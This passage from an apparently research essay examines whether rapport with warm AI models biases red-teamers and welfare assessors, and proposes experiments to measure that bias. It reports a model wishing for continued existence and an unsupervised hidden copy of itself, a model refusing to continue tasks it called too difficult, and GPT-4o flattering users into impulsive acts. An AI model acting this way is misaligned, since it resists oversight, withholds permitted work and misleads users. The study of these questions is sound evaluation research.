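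Anthropic calls these views concerning and very different from those in its standard interviews, where Mythos 5 didn't ask for power or continued existence. When Anthropic then added the standard interview questions to the end of the three sessions, the model's self-ratings were more negative than usual, so the drift had affected more than the topic of the therapy.

Safety testers need to know if a model wishes for an unsupervised copy of itself, but a tester who relied on the standard interviews would have reported that the model was settled and wanted only to be consulted.

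Long use also reveals behaviour that automated checks miss. Anthropic says several internal users reported that Mythos Preview sometimes gave up on a task, saying it was too difficult, and refused to continue even after several more exchanges. The company's monitoring of expressed emotion didn't detect this, but the reports were frequent enough that Anthropic doubts they were isolated incidents. Some people who talked at length with Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, said it told them plainly what it wanted, whereas the same underlying model hedged almost constantly in Anthropic's interviews.

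Survey research offers some support for a flexible approach. Bell and colleagues cite experiments by Conrad and Schober in which interviewers either stuck to a script or could explain what a question meant. People in typical situations answered accurately either way, but people in unusual situations did so only when the interviewer could explain the question. Red-teamers mostly look for unusual behaviour, so a fixed script may fail in the cases they most need to test. But these experiments support only flexibility, and a tester can be flexible without being friendly.

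The therapy sessions are also weaker evidence than they appear. Anthropic chose the three transcripts as illustrations, so they don't show how often such views come up, and Mythos 5's average drift across the audits was low. Therapists also tend to ask questions as if something is troubling the patient. A model that gives answers to fit the conversation will describe a trouble, just as it may act like a villain for a tester who is looking for one.

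### One face among many

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on new AI models, worries that people who explore models through long, personal conversations may come to believe the behavior they see there reveals the true model, when it is only one of many ways the model can behave. He has the same worry about Anthropic, whose staff might think that an interview that is obviously about the model's welfare brings out the true model.

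Mowshowitz has since spent more time talking to some of these explorers and is now far less worried that they are making this mistake. He may have learned that they are more careful than he had assumed. He also enjoyed the conversations, so rapport could have contributed to his change of mind.

Anthropic treats the usual assistant character as its reference point because most users meet that character. But it admits it does not clearly understand which of a model's opinions should count as "valid".

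Testers can often report what a model said without deciding whether it reflects a real desire. If a model expresses a wish for a hidden copy during a simulated therapy session, that tells testers how it behaves under those conditions, which is useful to anyone whose product might create them. One session isn't enough to show that the model secretly wants a hidden copy. To see how far the wish depends on rapport, the tester could raise the subject in new sessions, some warm, some neutral and some slanted the other way.

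Testers would need several warm sessions and several cold ones, because a model's answers vary even when the interviewer's approach stays much the same. In three long interviews with Anthropic's researchers, Mythos 5 put the probability that its welfare matters morally between 10% and 35%. A tester who held only one session of each kind could easily mistake a gap of that size for the effect of rapport.

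## What documented model assessments show about their testers

Developers describe their models at length in published assessments but write very little about the testers. In the few cases with enough detail to examine, rapport could explain part of what happened, but so could the tester's expectations, questions or pay.

### A thousand attacks, scored again

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, compared red-teamers' scores with those of outside reviewers. Their team at Anthropic had 324 American crowdworkers attack the company's early models 38,961 times. Workers wrote a short plan before each attack and scored its success from 0 to 4 afterwards. Three reviewers then scored 1,000 of the conversations on the same scale.

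The three reviewers and the attack's author often gave different scores. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no, counting 3 and above as yes, agreement rose to 0.49. Among the reviewers alone, it was 0.55.

The fair comparison is 0.49 with 0.55. Much of the gap between 0.32 and 0.55 comes from the change of scale, so it exaggerates how differently authors and reviewers judged the same conversations. Four raters make six pairs, three of which include the author. If the reviewers agreed with each other at 0.55, the author must have agreed with them at roughly 0.43 on average for the overall figure to be 0.49. Authors' own scores suggest that about 35% of attacks succeeded. At that rate, two reviewers would give the same verdict on about 80 attacks in 100, and an author and a reviewer on about 74.

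Rapport is unlikely to explain those six attacks. Most of the conversations lasted one to four turns, which leaves little time for a bond to form. The authors also knew what they had been trying to get, so they may have judged a reply against that goal rather than by how bad it looked. The reviewers shared a Slack channel where they could ask questions and compare examples, which may have made their standards more alike.

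Kappa also can't show whether the authors were more lenient or harsher than the reviewers. It would fall if an author who had warmed to the model played down a harmful reply, but also if one who was proud of a clever attack exaggerated the harm.

Models trained on human feedback gave less harmful replies as they got larger, according to an automated score, but testers reported no clear change in how successful their attacks were. The testers may have adjusted their standards to each model, counting a mild lapse by a well-behaved one as a success. However, the automated score was not an independent check, because Anthropic had trained these same models to do well on it.

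### An update that "felt" slightly off

In April 2025, expert testers and a small number of ordinary users tried a flattering version of GPT-4o before its full release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated tests looked good and the users seemed to like the model. Experienced model designers also spend a lot of time talking to each new model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it within four days.

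Experienced testers sensed a problem that user feedback had not revealed, even though the model was flattering them. This is some evidence that such testers can resist flattery.

But the two groups were answering different questions. Users showed which replies they liked through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side choices, while testers judged whether the model followed OpenAI's written guidelines, which discourage sycophancy. Users might have had misgivings too if OpenAI had asked them about that. The testers presumably also knew the previous version well, since the change in tone and style bothered some of them. A tester new to a model has no earlier experience of it to compare against.

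The testers didn't explicitly identify the flattery either, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI says the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. If experts who know about the risk feel only a vague unease about flattery this strong, they could easily miss a milder kind.

OpenAI doesn't say how many testers there were, how long they talked to the model or how many had misgivings, and it wrote its account after the failure. Testers may find something slightly off about most new models, and nobody has much reason to revisit those remarks when a launch goes well. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, writes that odd models are common in AI development, that it can be very hard to pin down what is wrong with them, and that people can end up trying to talk themselves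 into a verdict.

OpenAI had to weigh its testers' vague feeling against good scores and chose the scores, but the testers' judgement turned out to be better. The company has since promised to block launches on qualitative evidence even when the scores are good. This gives testers' feelings more weight, which will help only if those feelings are reliable.

Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompts and rates the replies. Schulman was talking about how developers collect training data, but red-teamers who rate their own sessions are in the same position.

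### Twenty hours with a psychiatrist

The psychiatrist who assessed Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 had far more time to form a bond with it. The assessment took about 20 hours and used a psychodynamic approach, which looks for the unconscious patterns and emotional conflicts behind someone's behaviour. Thirty-minute sessions took place three or four times a week and added up to blocks of four to six hours. Each block took place in a single context window, so the model's replies could draw on everything the two had said since the block began.

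According to Anthropic, the psychiatrist assessed Mythos Preview mostly favourably, describing a relatively healthy personality, a good grasp of reality and high impulse control. The model's main concerns were aloneness, the lack of continuity between conversations, uncertainty about its identity, and a compulsion to perform and earn its worth. It was also "hyper-attuned to the therapist's every word" and wanted the psychiatrist to treat it as a genuine subject rather than a performing tool.

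Rapport could have biased this verdict. Many people would be touched by someone who listened that closely and asked for real contact. The psychiatrist also reported that the model managed its emotions better as the sessions went on. The model may have changed, since its later replies followed hours of supportive conversation, but the psychiatrist may equally have been getting used to the model or growing fond of it.

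A psychodynamic assessor expects to find inner conflict, and a model this attuned may express conflict in response, as Mythos 5 may have done in its simulated therapy sessions. The psychiatrist also predicted that the model might be mildly rigid instead of adapting itself to every user. That prediction is hard to reconcile with hyper-attunement, unless the model was more attuned to the psychiatrist than to other people.

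Anthropic's account mentions no second clinician and no blinding. A second clinician could have read the transcripts without knowing the first one's conclusions or which model had produced them. Anthropic calls the assessment exploratory and says the psychiatrist did not treat the findings as evidence of underlying human-like processes.

Anthropic's automated audits also support the favourable part of the verdict. In about 2,300 investigations of each model, Mythos Preview did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 on almost every measure related to welfare. No human talked to the model in those audits, so human fondness for it could not have inflated the scores. However, the audits have another weakness, because one of the two judges was Mythos Preview itself.

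The psychiatrist also designed a test of 475 separate prompts, which left no time for rapport. Most were emotionally charged and meant to trigger one of eight psychological defences, such as denial or projection, and 75 were controls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the replies with a clinical rubric and found defences in 2% of Mythos Preview's replies, against 4% for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, 11% for Opus 4.1 and 15% for Opus 4.

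This supports the psychiatrist's impression that the model rarely became defensive. But the gap between 2% and 4% is only about ten replies, and a Claude model was judging other Claude models. The test also did not cover the more striking findings, such as aloneness and the need to earn its worth, which came only from the long conversations, where rapport had the most time to develop.

### 259 interviews instead of one long relationship

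Eleos AI, a research organisation that studies whether AI systems could have morally important experiences, held 259 interviews with two intermediate versions of Mythos Preview and also ran automated tests. Holding many separate interviews should limit the influence of any one conversation, but the interviewers may carry their liking for the model, or their theories about it, from one to the next.

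| | Psychiatrist's sessions | Eleos AI's interviews | Psychiatrist's prompt test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | About 20 hours | 259 interviews | 475 prompts |
| Contact with the model | Blocks of 4–6 hours | Separate conversations | One prompt and one reply |
| Judge | The psychiatrist | Eleos AI's researchers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Main finding | Relatively healthy, but troubled by aloneness and a need to earn its worth | Calm about its nature and less suggestible than Opus 4 | Defensive in 2% of replies |

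The two human assessments disagree in part. The psychiatrist found that discontinuity was one of the model's core concerns, while Eleos AI found that the model spoke calmly about being ephemeral. Hours of rapport with the psychiatrist may have brought out a worry that Eleos AI's interviews missed, or the psychiatrist's search for worries may have produced one. The assessors also worked with unfinished versions of the model, which may have behaved differently. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Mythos Preview consistently told Eleos AI that it wanted lasting memories, and it could be calm about lacking them while still wanting them.

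Anthropic says that Eleos AI's results largely support its own. But Eleos AI also found that the model's answers closely matched a section on "Claude's nature" in the constitution, which Anthropic uses in training. This makes the agreement weaker evidence than it seems, because two assessors who hear the same trained answers will agree whether or not the answers are true.

Eleos AI also compared what Mythos Preview said with what it did. The model said it preferred creative and complex tasks, but in automated tests it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones. In the interviews, it also said it did some kinds of work only reluctantly. Eleos AI tested this with requests for upbeat corporate prose. The model wrote the prose without protest when instructed to, but it often declined if the user didn't care whether the job got done. An interviewer's fondness for the model can't explain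 that result, because it depends on what the model did, not on how sincere it sounded.

Robert Long, who founded Eleos AI, is similarly cautious about the feelings models report. Claude sometimes says it gets lonely between conversations, although it isn't doing anything then. Long told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that he doesn't dismiss such claims, but there are reasons to wonder, "Do you really, though?"

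Mythos Preview raised the same doubt in 83% of Anthropic's automated interviews, expressing concern that its reports were unreliable because they came from its training. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that it was the first model to tell Anthropic's welfare team that their assessments could not be trusted. Assessors should take that warning seriously, but it can also make a model seem unusually frank and so lead them to believe the rest of what it says.

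### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the chatbot he was testing was sentient. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, he had been checking systems based on LaMDA, a Google language model, for hate speech and other toxic behaviour. He then submitted an argument for the chatbot's sentience, supported by transcripts of nine conversations. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, wrote that the one thing AI researchers could agree on was that Lemoine was wrong.

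Lemoine's task changed from finding toxic output to judging sentience, which is far harder for anyone else to check. He and a colleague began the published interview, held that March, by asking LaMDA whether it would like to work on a project with them. The introduction to *Is LaMDA Sentient?* claims that LaMDA's main wish was to be known, heard and respected as a person. The psychiatrist later reported a similar wish in Mythos Preview. The two unrelated models may have expressed this wish because sympathetic questioners invite it, or because human writing has many characters who want the same thing.

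The published record makes it hard to tell how much the questions contributed to LaMDA's answers. Lemoine (2022), in *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, explains that the interview combined several chat sessions, and that he and his colleague edited their own prompts for readability but never LaMDA's replies. This hides the original wording of the prompts, which a reviewer would most need to see. If an original prompt was more leading than the edited one, LaMDA's answer will look more spontaneous than it was. According to Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient*, the document maintains that the result was faithful to the source conversations.

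People who hadn't taken part were less impressed. ZDNet's *Sentient?* went through the transcript of roughly 5,000 words and concluded that LaMDA felt like a typical chatbot. We would expect this difference between participant and reader if rapport had influenced the participant's belief. But ZDNet's writer already knew about the claim and the ridicule it had attracted, so this was not a blinded review.

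Google told Business Insider that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had made claims like Lemoine's. If friendly conversation were enough to produce his belief, Google should have heard from more of them. Lemoine's own outlook, or the unusual direction of his questions, probably mattered more than anything LaMDA did in all its conversations.

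But Google had an interest in playing the matter down, and employees who privately agreed with Lemoine had little to gain by saying so. Rapport could also have shifted many testers' views slightly without turning any of them into a public advocate. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher, predicted that "if one person perceives consciousness today, then more will tomorrow", according to Michigan Public (2022). In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendly models made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI is conscious, which suggests she was right.

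A tester can understand how language models work and still believe that a particular system is sentient, as Blake Lemoine did with LaMDA. In Mind Matters' *Transcript 228 Blake Lemoine Episode 1* (2023), he correctly explains that GPT-3 produces whatever text is most probable after the prompt. He didn't think this ruled out sentience in LaMDA, because he saw its language model as only one of many components.

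In a later case, in 2025, the psychotherapist Robert Saltzman addressed Claude "not as a user but as an analyst", according to Longreads' *Conversations with Claude* (2025). He was surprised by how well it responded, and admired that it reconsidered its claims when pressed and had no self-image to defend. He still thought it was probably not conscious at all. Saltzman wasn't testing the model for anyone, and this is only a single case, like the earlier one. But his account shows that someone can enjoy a long, personal exchange with a model without changing their mind about what it is.

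### What the work does to red-teamers

For many red-teamers, the strongest feelings at work come from the harmful content rather than from liking the model. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or red-team harmful content for a living, and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red-teaming. The researchers found that the better red-teamers were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. One red-teamer had studied white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk.

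These feelings could affect a test in ways that resemble the effects of rapport. A tester who feels guilty about provoking the model may stop early, just as a tester who likes it might. One interviewee said that becoming hardened to harmful content "can cloud" a person's judgement. Hardened testers may underrate the harm in a reply, as might testers who like the model. Comparing a tester's ratings of several models could separate these two explanations, since hardening should lower the harm ratings for every model and fondness only for the model the tester likes.

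The red-teamers in the survey typically spent 15 hours a week on harmful content, in stretches of an hour and a half. Sessions of several hours may therefore be unusual, though a survey of nine people in 2023 is weak evidence about red-teaming today.

Testers' feelings can also change within a much shorter session. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups had 45 minutes to get biased replies from a model. Some found its bluntness funny at first, but their amusement faded as the replies became more realistic and personal. Even so, 14 of the 20 said the session was too short and were disappointed that they couldn't keep exploring. So a tester who wants to keep talking to a model doesn't necessarily like it.

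*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study based on 28 interviews, quotes a red-teamer who described "a trance state of trial and error" and could get trapped in it for an hour or two. This person was absorbed by the puzzle, not by rapport with the model, but anyone that absorbed has little attention left for checking whether a reply is true.

The people in that study mostly described the model as a fortress to get into or an object to push around, which doesn't suggest affection. One liked to call prompts "spells" and models "demons". He said this helped him stay honest and avoid "believing your own hype" about what the models could do. This may work for him, but calling a model a demon still treats it as a character, which is one way to form a bond with it.

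Many red-teamers could be fond of models without such studies showing it, because the interviewers mostly asked about other things. Ren and colleagues asked how people reacted to harmful content and how they got on with colleagues. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues asked about motives, types of harm and methods of evaluation.

### Rewards for finding faults

Red-teamers often have something to gain from a model's failures, which should work against any leniency. Many of the people in *Summon a Demon and Bind it* enjoyed the credit they got for sharing their results online, and one had written a post about ChatGPT that 100,000 people saw. Another hoped to get a job doing this work. A third wanted to show that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, didn't have the technology under control.

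A tester with these motives will probably report the failures they find, but may look for the wrong ones. Several participants doubted that the offensive replies that attract the most attention are the most harmful. According to the study, toxic language also matters less if the tester had to goad the model for twenty turns to get it, while a leak of private information after twenty turns is still serious. A tester who wants an audience may be tempted to leave the goading out of the report.

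Pay can reward speed rather than leniency or suspicion. Most of Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations they completed, so they could earn more by working faster. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a group, changing only the group and the term's first letter. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so one busy tester's habits or biases can affect a large share of the results.

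Inside companies, testers can face the opposite pressure. Besides the tester whose furious leaders halted the attacks, Ren and colleagues interviewed one whose boss implied from the start of an exercise that the testers should go easy on the defenders. On the fifth day, the boss hinted that they should let the defenders win, to save a lot of trouble later. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers.

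Friendly relations with developers can narrow a test even when nobody applies pressure. Another participant said that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines, which makes them less creative. When a company's own testers produce a lenient report, the reason may be that they want to stay on good terms with the people who built the model, not that the model charmed them.

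## How to measure the bias

In each of those cases, the tester's expectations, questions or pay could have produced the same verdict as rapport. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning testers to versions of the model that differ in warmth. Researchers have already tried most parts of this design.

### Some testers talk and others read

The researchers would recruit one pool of testers and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would hold a session with a warm version of a model, another would hold one with a neutral version of the same model, and the third would only read the transcripts. Everyone would get the same brief and rate the model on the same scale.

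The readers must come from the same pool as the testers. They did not in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, where the readers were students earning course credit and the live interrogators were recruited through social media.

Testers also shouldn't know that the experiment is about warmth. Ganguli and colleagues assigned their crowdworkers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they had. Testers will notice that a model is friendly, but they don't need to know that another version exists.

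The estimate of the bias is then:

(tester − reader, warm) − (tester − reader, neutral)

The first bracket measures how much more kindly testers rate the warm model than readers of the same sessions do. But testers and readers may also differ for reasons unrelated to warmth. For example, testers know what they were trying to get, and people seem to believe a conversation partner more readily than onlookers do. The second bracket measures the gap due to these other reasons so that the researchers can subtract it.

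Anyone measuring this bias can't assume that users and outsiders ordinarily give the same ratings. In the chatbot conversations that Numaya and colleagues collected, users rated factual chats 3.96 out of 5 on average, while outsiders rated them 3.56. For emotional chats, the averages were almost the same, at 3.47 for users and 3.50 for outsiders. The outsiders rated only about a third of the conversations, so these averages are not strictly comparable.

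The table shows how the estimate would work with invented ratings of honesty, from 1 to 7.

| Who rates the sessions (invented data) | Warm version | Neutral version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 5.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Readers of the full transcripts | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Readers of transcripts without the warm passages | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.1 |

Having a warm conversation instead of reading one adds an estimated 0.4 points of leniency, which is (5.6 − 5.0) − (4.8 − 4.6).

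### Warm words and easier questions

The 0.4 points capture only part of the effect of warmth, because warm text can sway readers too. If reading a compliment to someone else swayed people as much as receiving one, the estimate would be zero however biased the testers were.

The experiment therefore needs a third group, who read transcripts with the warm passages removed. In the invented data, these readers rate the warm version 4.7 instead of 5.0, so the warm wording raised the ratings of the readers who saw it by 0.3 points. Adding this to the earlier 0.4 puts the effect of warmth on the testers' judgement at 0.7 points.

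An editor must take care to remove warmth without removing evidence. In the invented exchange about the dodgy reference, the editor could cut "I feel awful" but would have to leave the false admission, because readers should be judging that. The editor should also cut some harmless padding from the neutral transcripts, in case the cuts themselves make a model look evasive.

The last 0.1 points reflect what happened in the sessions. Testers who liked the model may have asked it easier questions. This would be an elicitation effect, and the main estimate can't detect it, because testers and readers see the same answers.

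To measure the bias, researchers would have to look at what testers did as well as how they rated the model. They could count how often testers pressed after a vague answer, how many of their questions were leading and how soon they stopped. They could also put the questions from the warm sessions to the neutral version. If the neutral version looks better on those questions than on the ones its own testers wrote, the warm version's testers probably asked easier questions. This works best for opening questions, since later ones often refer to replies that the neutral version never gave.

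### Making the same model warm

Another possibility is that the warm version actually behaved differently. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models on replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. On questions about facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models' error rate averaged 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Two models trained on cold replies did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth seems to have caused the extra errors.

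So a warm version may deserve a lower rating than the neutral one. If testers rate the two equally, that could already be leniency.

The warm version might also be easier to attack. The warm models in that study refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. But Cheung and Yang (2026) report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that training for warmth makes models more susceptible to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules.

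Instructing a model to be warm reduced its accuracy less, and less consistently, than training it to be warm. But red-teamers are good at getting models to ignore instructions. Kirk and colleagues instead adjusted the model's internal activity, which participants can't easily override by typing. Before their main trial, they checked with 297 people that each step of the adjustment made the model friendlier by a similar amount and left its replies coherent. Coherent replies can still be wrong, so an experiment on testers would also need to check accuracy.

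Another approach would be to have the neutral model write every reply and a second model add warmth before the tester sees it. The neutral model's record of the conversation would contain its plain replies, not the warmer versions. This should keep the facts the same in both versions, as long as someone checks the rewrites. It would go wrong if the tester responded to an added compliment, because the compliment wouldn't be in the neutral model's record.

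### Sessions with a known answer

If testers rate the warm model higher than readers do, the testers may be too lenient or the readers too harsh. A shared rating scale can't show which is true because nobody knows the correct rating.

Survey researchers have the same difficulty. In *Interviewer Effects in Standardized Surveys*, Ackermann-Piek, Schröder and colleagues (2019) explain that few studies measure interviewer bias because doing so usually requires a true value, which is rarely available. One exception they cite compared the grades people claimed in interviews with their actual grades and found that the claimed grades were higher.

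Researchers can plant a fault so that they know what a tester should find. For instance, they might set up a coding agent to report that a test passed when it never ran. They would do this in half of the sessions with each version of the model and leave the other half clean. Without the clean sessions, a tester who accused every model of lying would seem perfectly accurate.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that testers complete 40 faulty and 40 clean sessions with each version. With the warm version, they report the fault in 20 of the faulty sessions and wrongly report a fault in 4 of the clean ones. With the neutral version, they report the fault in 30 of the faulty sessions and wrongly report a fault in 11 of the clean ones.

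The warm version's testers missed twice as many faults, but they also reported fewer faults that weren't there. The formula d′ = z(H) − z(F) can separate accuracy from leniency here, as it does in lie detection. H is now the share of planted faults that testers reported, and F is the share of clean sessions in which they reported a fault. d′ is about 1.3 for both versions. Warmth would have made these testers more reluctant to report faults without making them any worse at telling faulty sessions from clean ones.

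Researchers can also use planted faults to tell whether testers are misjudging the model's answers or failing to draw the faults out. Some faults should appear whatever the tester asks, so a tester who misses one has misjudged an answer they saw. Others should appear only if the tester presses the model twice on the same point. If testers with the warm version miss more of these hidden faults but no more of the visible ones, they are interpreting the answers well enough but not asking hard enough questions.

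Testers who learn that faults have been planted may spend the session hunting for them and ignore everything else. Researchers also can't plant real distress in a model, or be sure that a session without planted faults contains none. So they can use planted faults to test whether warmth makes testers miss a false report, but they would still have to study judgements about a model's welfare by comparing ratings without knowing which is right.

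### Strict and lenient testers

Some testers are stricter than others with every model. Survey researchers call this kind of difference between interviewers' results "interviewer variance", as distinct from "interviewer bias", which shifts all interviewers' results in the same direction. Variance makes results less certain, and with only a few testers it can easily be mistaken for an effect of the model's warmth.

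The usual measure is ρ (rho), the share of the total variance in the results that is due to differences between interviewers:

ρ = variance between interviewers / (variance between interviewers + variance within interviewers)

When ρ is above zero, sessions by the same tester tend to resemble each other, so each extra one adds less information than a session by someone new. The design effect measures the loss:

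design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of sessions per tester. With 10 testers, 20 sessions each and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the 200 sessions carry as much information as about 200 / 1.95 ≈ 103 independent ones. If 40 testers did five sessions each, the design effect would be 1.2 and the 200 sessions would be equivalent to about 167 independent ones.

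Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, give values of ρ in surveys from 0.001 to 0.20 and above, with medians typically below 0.02, so 0.05 is fairly high by that standard. But Brunton-Smith, Sturgis and Leckie, in *Detecting and understanding interviewer effects on survey data*, review evidence that interviewers affect answers more when questions are sensitive, open-ended or about attitudes, or require probing. Much of a red-teaming session fits that description. If ρ were 0.20 for red-teamers, the 200 sessions in the example would give only as much information as about 42 independent sessions.

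Estimating the real figure would take many testers. *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* examined nine surveys and found that estimates of ρ were unstable even with 30 to 40 interviewers. Researchers would also need to assign sessions to testers at random. If the strictest testers always got the worst models, ρ would partly measure differences between models.

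The problem gets worse when a few people make most of the attacks. The 50 or so busiest crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' study made about 31,000 attacks, or more than 600 each. If ρ was 0.05, those attacks gave only as much information as about 970 independent ones. Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for differences in testers' ability, and their main results held.

An experiment on warmth could easily be too small. Suppose five testers hold a total of 100 sessions with the warm version, another five hold 100 with the neutral one, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If the sessions were independent, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups' average ratings would be about 0.33 points. A design effect of 1.95 raises it to about 0.46, and with only ten testers the true margin would be wider. In ordinary users, a model's approval raised trust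 by slightly less than half a point, so this experiment could miss an effect that size in testers.

If each tester tried both versions, differences in how strict the testers are would cancel out. But they would judge the second version by comparison with the first, and they might guess what the experiment was about. Recruiting more testers is probably better, though expensive.

Readers also differ in strictness. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), crowdworkers rated 200 conversations about films on 18 qualities. For 17 of the qualities, differences in strictness and other noise hid any difference between conversations. After adjusting for strictness, the researchers found some agreement on which conversations were better. Differences between conversations then explained 26% of the variation in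 individual ratings of trust, but only 15% for rapport.

At those rates, averaging the ratings of about nine readers per transcript would meet the usual standard for good reliability (0.75) for trust, and rapport would take about 17. The rates come from conversations between people. Trained readers of red-teaming transcripts might do better, but one reader per transcript would probably still be too few.

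Müller and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which readers' ratings of satisfaction, trust and several other qualities mostly reflected one overall impression. A reader's rating of honesty could reflect how good the model seemed in general. Answers to a narrower question, such as whether the model admitted that a test never ran, should be less affected.

### Low agreement isn't bias

Published assessments are more likely to report how well raters agreed than to compare them in an experiment. The usual statistic is kappa:

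κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the raters agreed, and p_e is how often they would have agreed by chance, given how often each used each verdict. Kappa is therefore lower than the raw percentage of agreement, sometimes by a lot. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI agents that try to persuade each other, two people rated each of 53 transcripts. They agreed 68% of the time on one task, for a kappa of 0.27, and 76% of the time on another, for a kappa of 0.14. Chance alone would therefore have produced about 56% agreement on the first task and 72% on the second.

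This matters in red-teaming because serious faults can be rare. If two raters both pass nearly every transcript, they will agree most of the time by chance, and a few disagreements can make kappa very low.

Raters may also disagree because they count different things, even if none of them likes or dislikes an agent. In the same study, an automated scorer counted any offer to change a proposal, whenever it came. Human raters didn't count offers made after the other agent had rejected the proposal, and they confirmed only 38% of the scorer's findings on this point.

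The same person can also rate a conversation differently the second time. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of models' emotional intelligence, describes a participant who re-rated their own conversation weeks later. They matched about 80% of their original answers on one set of yes-or-no judgements and 60% of their choices between pairs. This is only one person, but similar inconsistency could explain some of the disagreement between a tester and a reader.

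Above all, kappa doesn't show which way the raters differ. In the next table, a tester and a reader both judge whether each of 100 transcripts contains a fault. The numbers are invented.

| | Random disagreement | Lenient tester |
|---|---|---|
| Both find a fault | 20 | 20 |
| Only the tester finds one | 10 | 2 |
| Only the reader finds one | 10 | 18 |
| Neither finds one | 60 | 60 |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.54 |

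Kappa is slightly higher for the lenient tester, who missed 18 faults that the reader found. To look for bias, researchers should compare the two middle rows. A lopsided result would show only that the tester was more lenient than the reader. Researchers would also need a comparison with neutral sessions to connect that leniency to the model's warmth.

High agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since a tester and a reader who are both charmed by the model will agree with each other. Raters can also be fairly accurate while agreeing little more than they would by chance. In *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), four people judged whom a speaker in a virtual world was addressing. On 25 items that included the speakers' locations, they were right 71.6% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.10.

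### Ratings during the session

Testers could rate how honest the model seems and how much they like it every half hour, since a single rating at the end of a session can't show when their opinion changed. If liking rises first and the honesty rating follows, with no new evidence of honesty in between, rapport becomes a more plausible explanation for the higher honesty rating.

Repeated ratings can show how the gap between a model's versions changes over time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants rated how engaging the model was after each of 20 conversations. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points out of 100 per conversation and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so about half of the narrowing came from people warming to the cold versions. A tester might likewise grow fond of a neutral model over a long session, which would make the difference between the friendly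 and neutral versions look smaller.

Ratings can also change within minutes. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) reports that one person's rating of how strange a conversation felt rose from 2 to 5 in four turns. The study's four participants rated their enjoyment 3.92 on average during the conversation and 4.50 afterwards. Four people are far too few to establish a pattern, but a final rating can differ from the average of what someone felt during the conversation.

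Fatigue and learning both make drift hard to interpret. A tester who stops pressing in the third hour may be fond of the model or may just be tired. Olson and colleagues note that survey interviewers speed up as they gain experience. The students who read Turing test transcripts became more accurate as they went along, although nobody told them which answers were right. A tester's rating could therefore rise because they have learned that the model's odd phrasing is harmless.

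Comparing drift between the warm and neutral versions removes the effects of fatigue and learning common to both. But a warm model might make the work less tiring, or its compliments might make testers think they have learned enough. Warmth would then affect the result partly through fatigue and learning, so subtracting them would be a mistake.

Readers can rate half-hour extracts in random order, so that their own tiredness doesn't always affect the extracts from the third hour. If testers' ratings rise over the session while readers' ratings of the same extracts stay level, the change is probably in the testers. Each extract needs a short factual summary of what came before, because an answer can look honest until the reader knows that it contradicts one from the first hour.

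A more direct test would be to hand some live sessions to new testers after two hours. The model would still have the whole conversation as its input, but the new testers would be rested and have no history with it. If they rate the next half hour lower than testers who stayed on do, fatigue or attachment could be the reason. Giving some of the original testers a long break before they continue would help separate the two, since a break should relieve fatigue more than attachment.

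Asking testers to rate the model every half hour could itself reduce the bias, because it reminds them that they are there to judge. Some testers should therefore rate the model only at the end. If their final ratings are higher, the repeated requests may have kept the other testers more critical.

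## Blinded transcript review and other safeguards

An experiment can estimate how much a warm model biases testers on average, but it can't correct the assessment of a model due for release next month. To protect a single assessment, the team can have outsiders do a blinded review of the transcripts. Reviewers can't see how the model would have answered questions the tester never asked, so the team also has to change how it runs the sessions.

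### The steps of a blinded review

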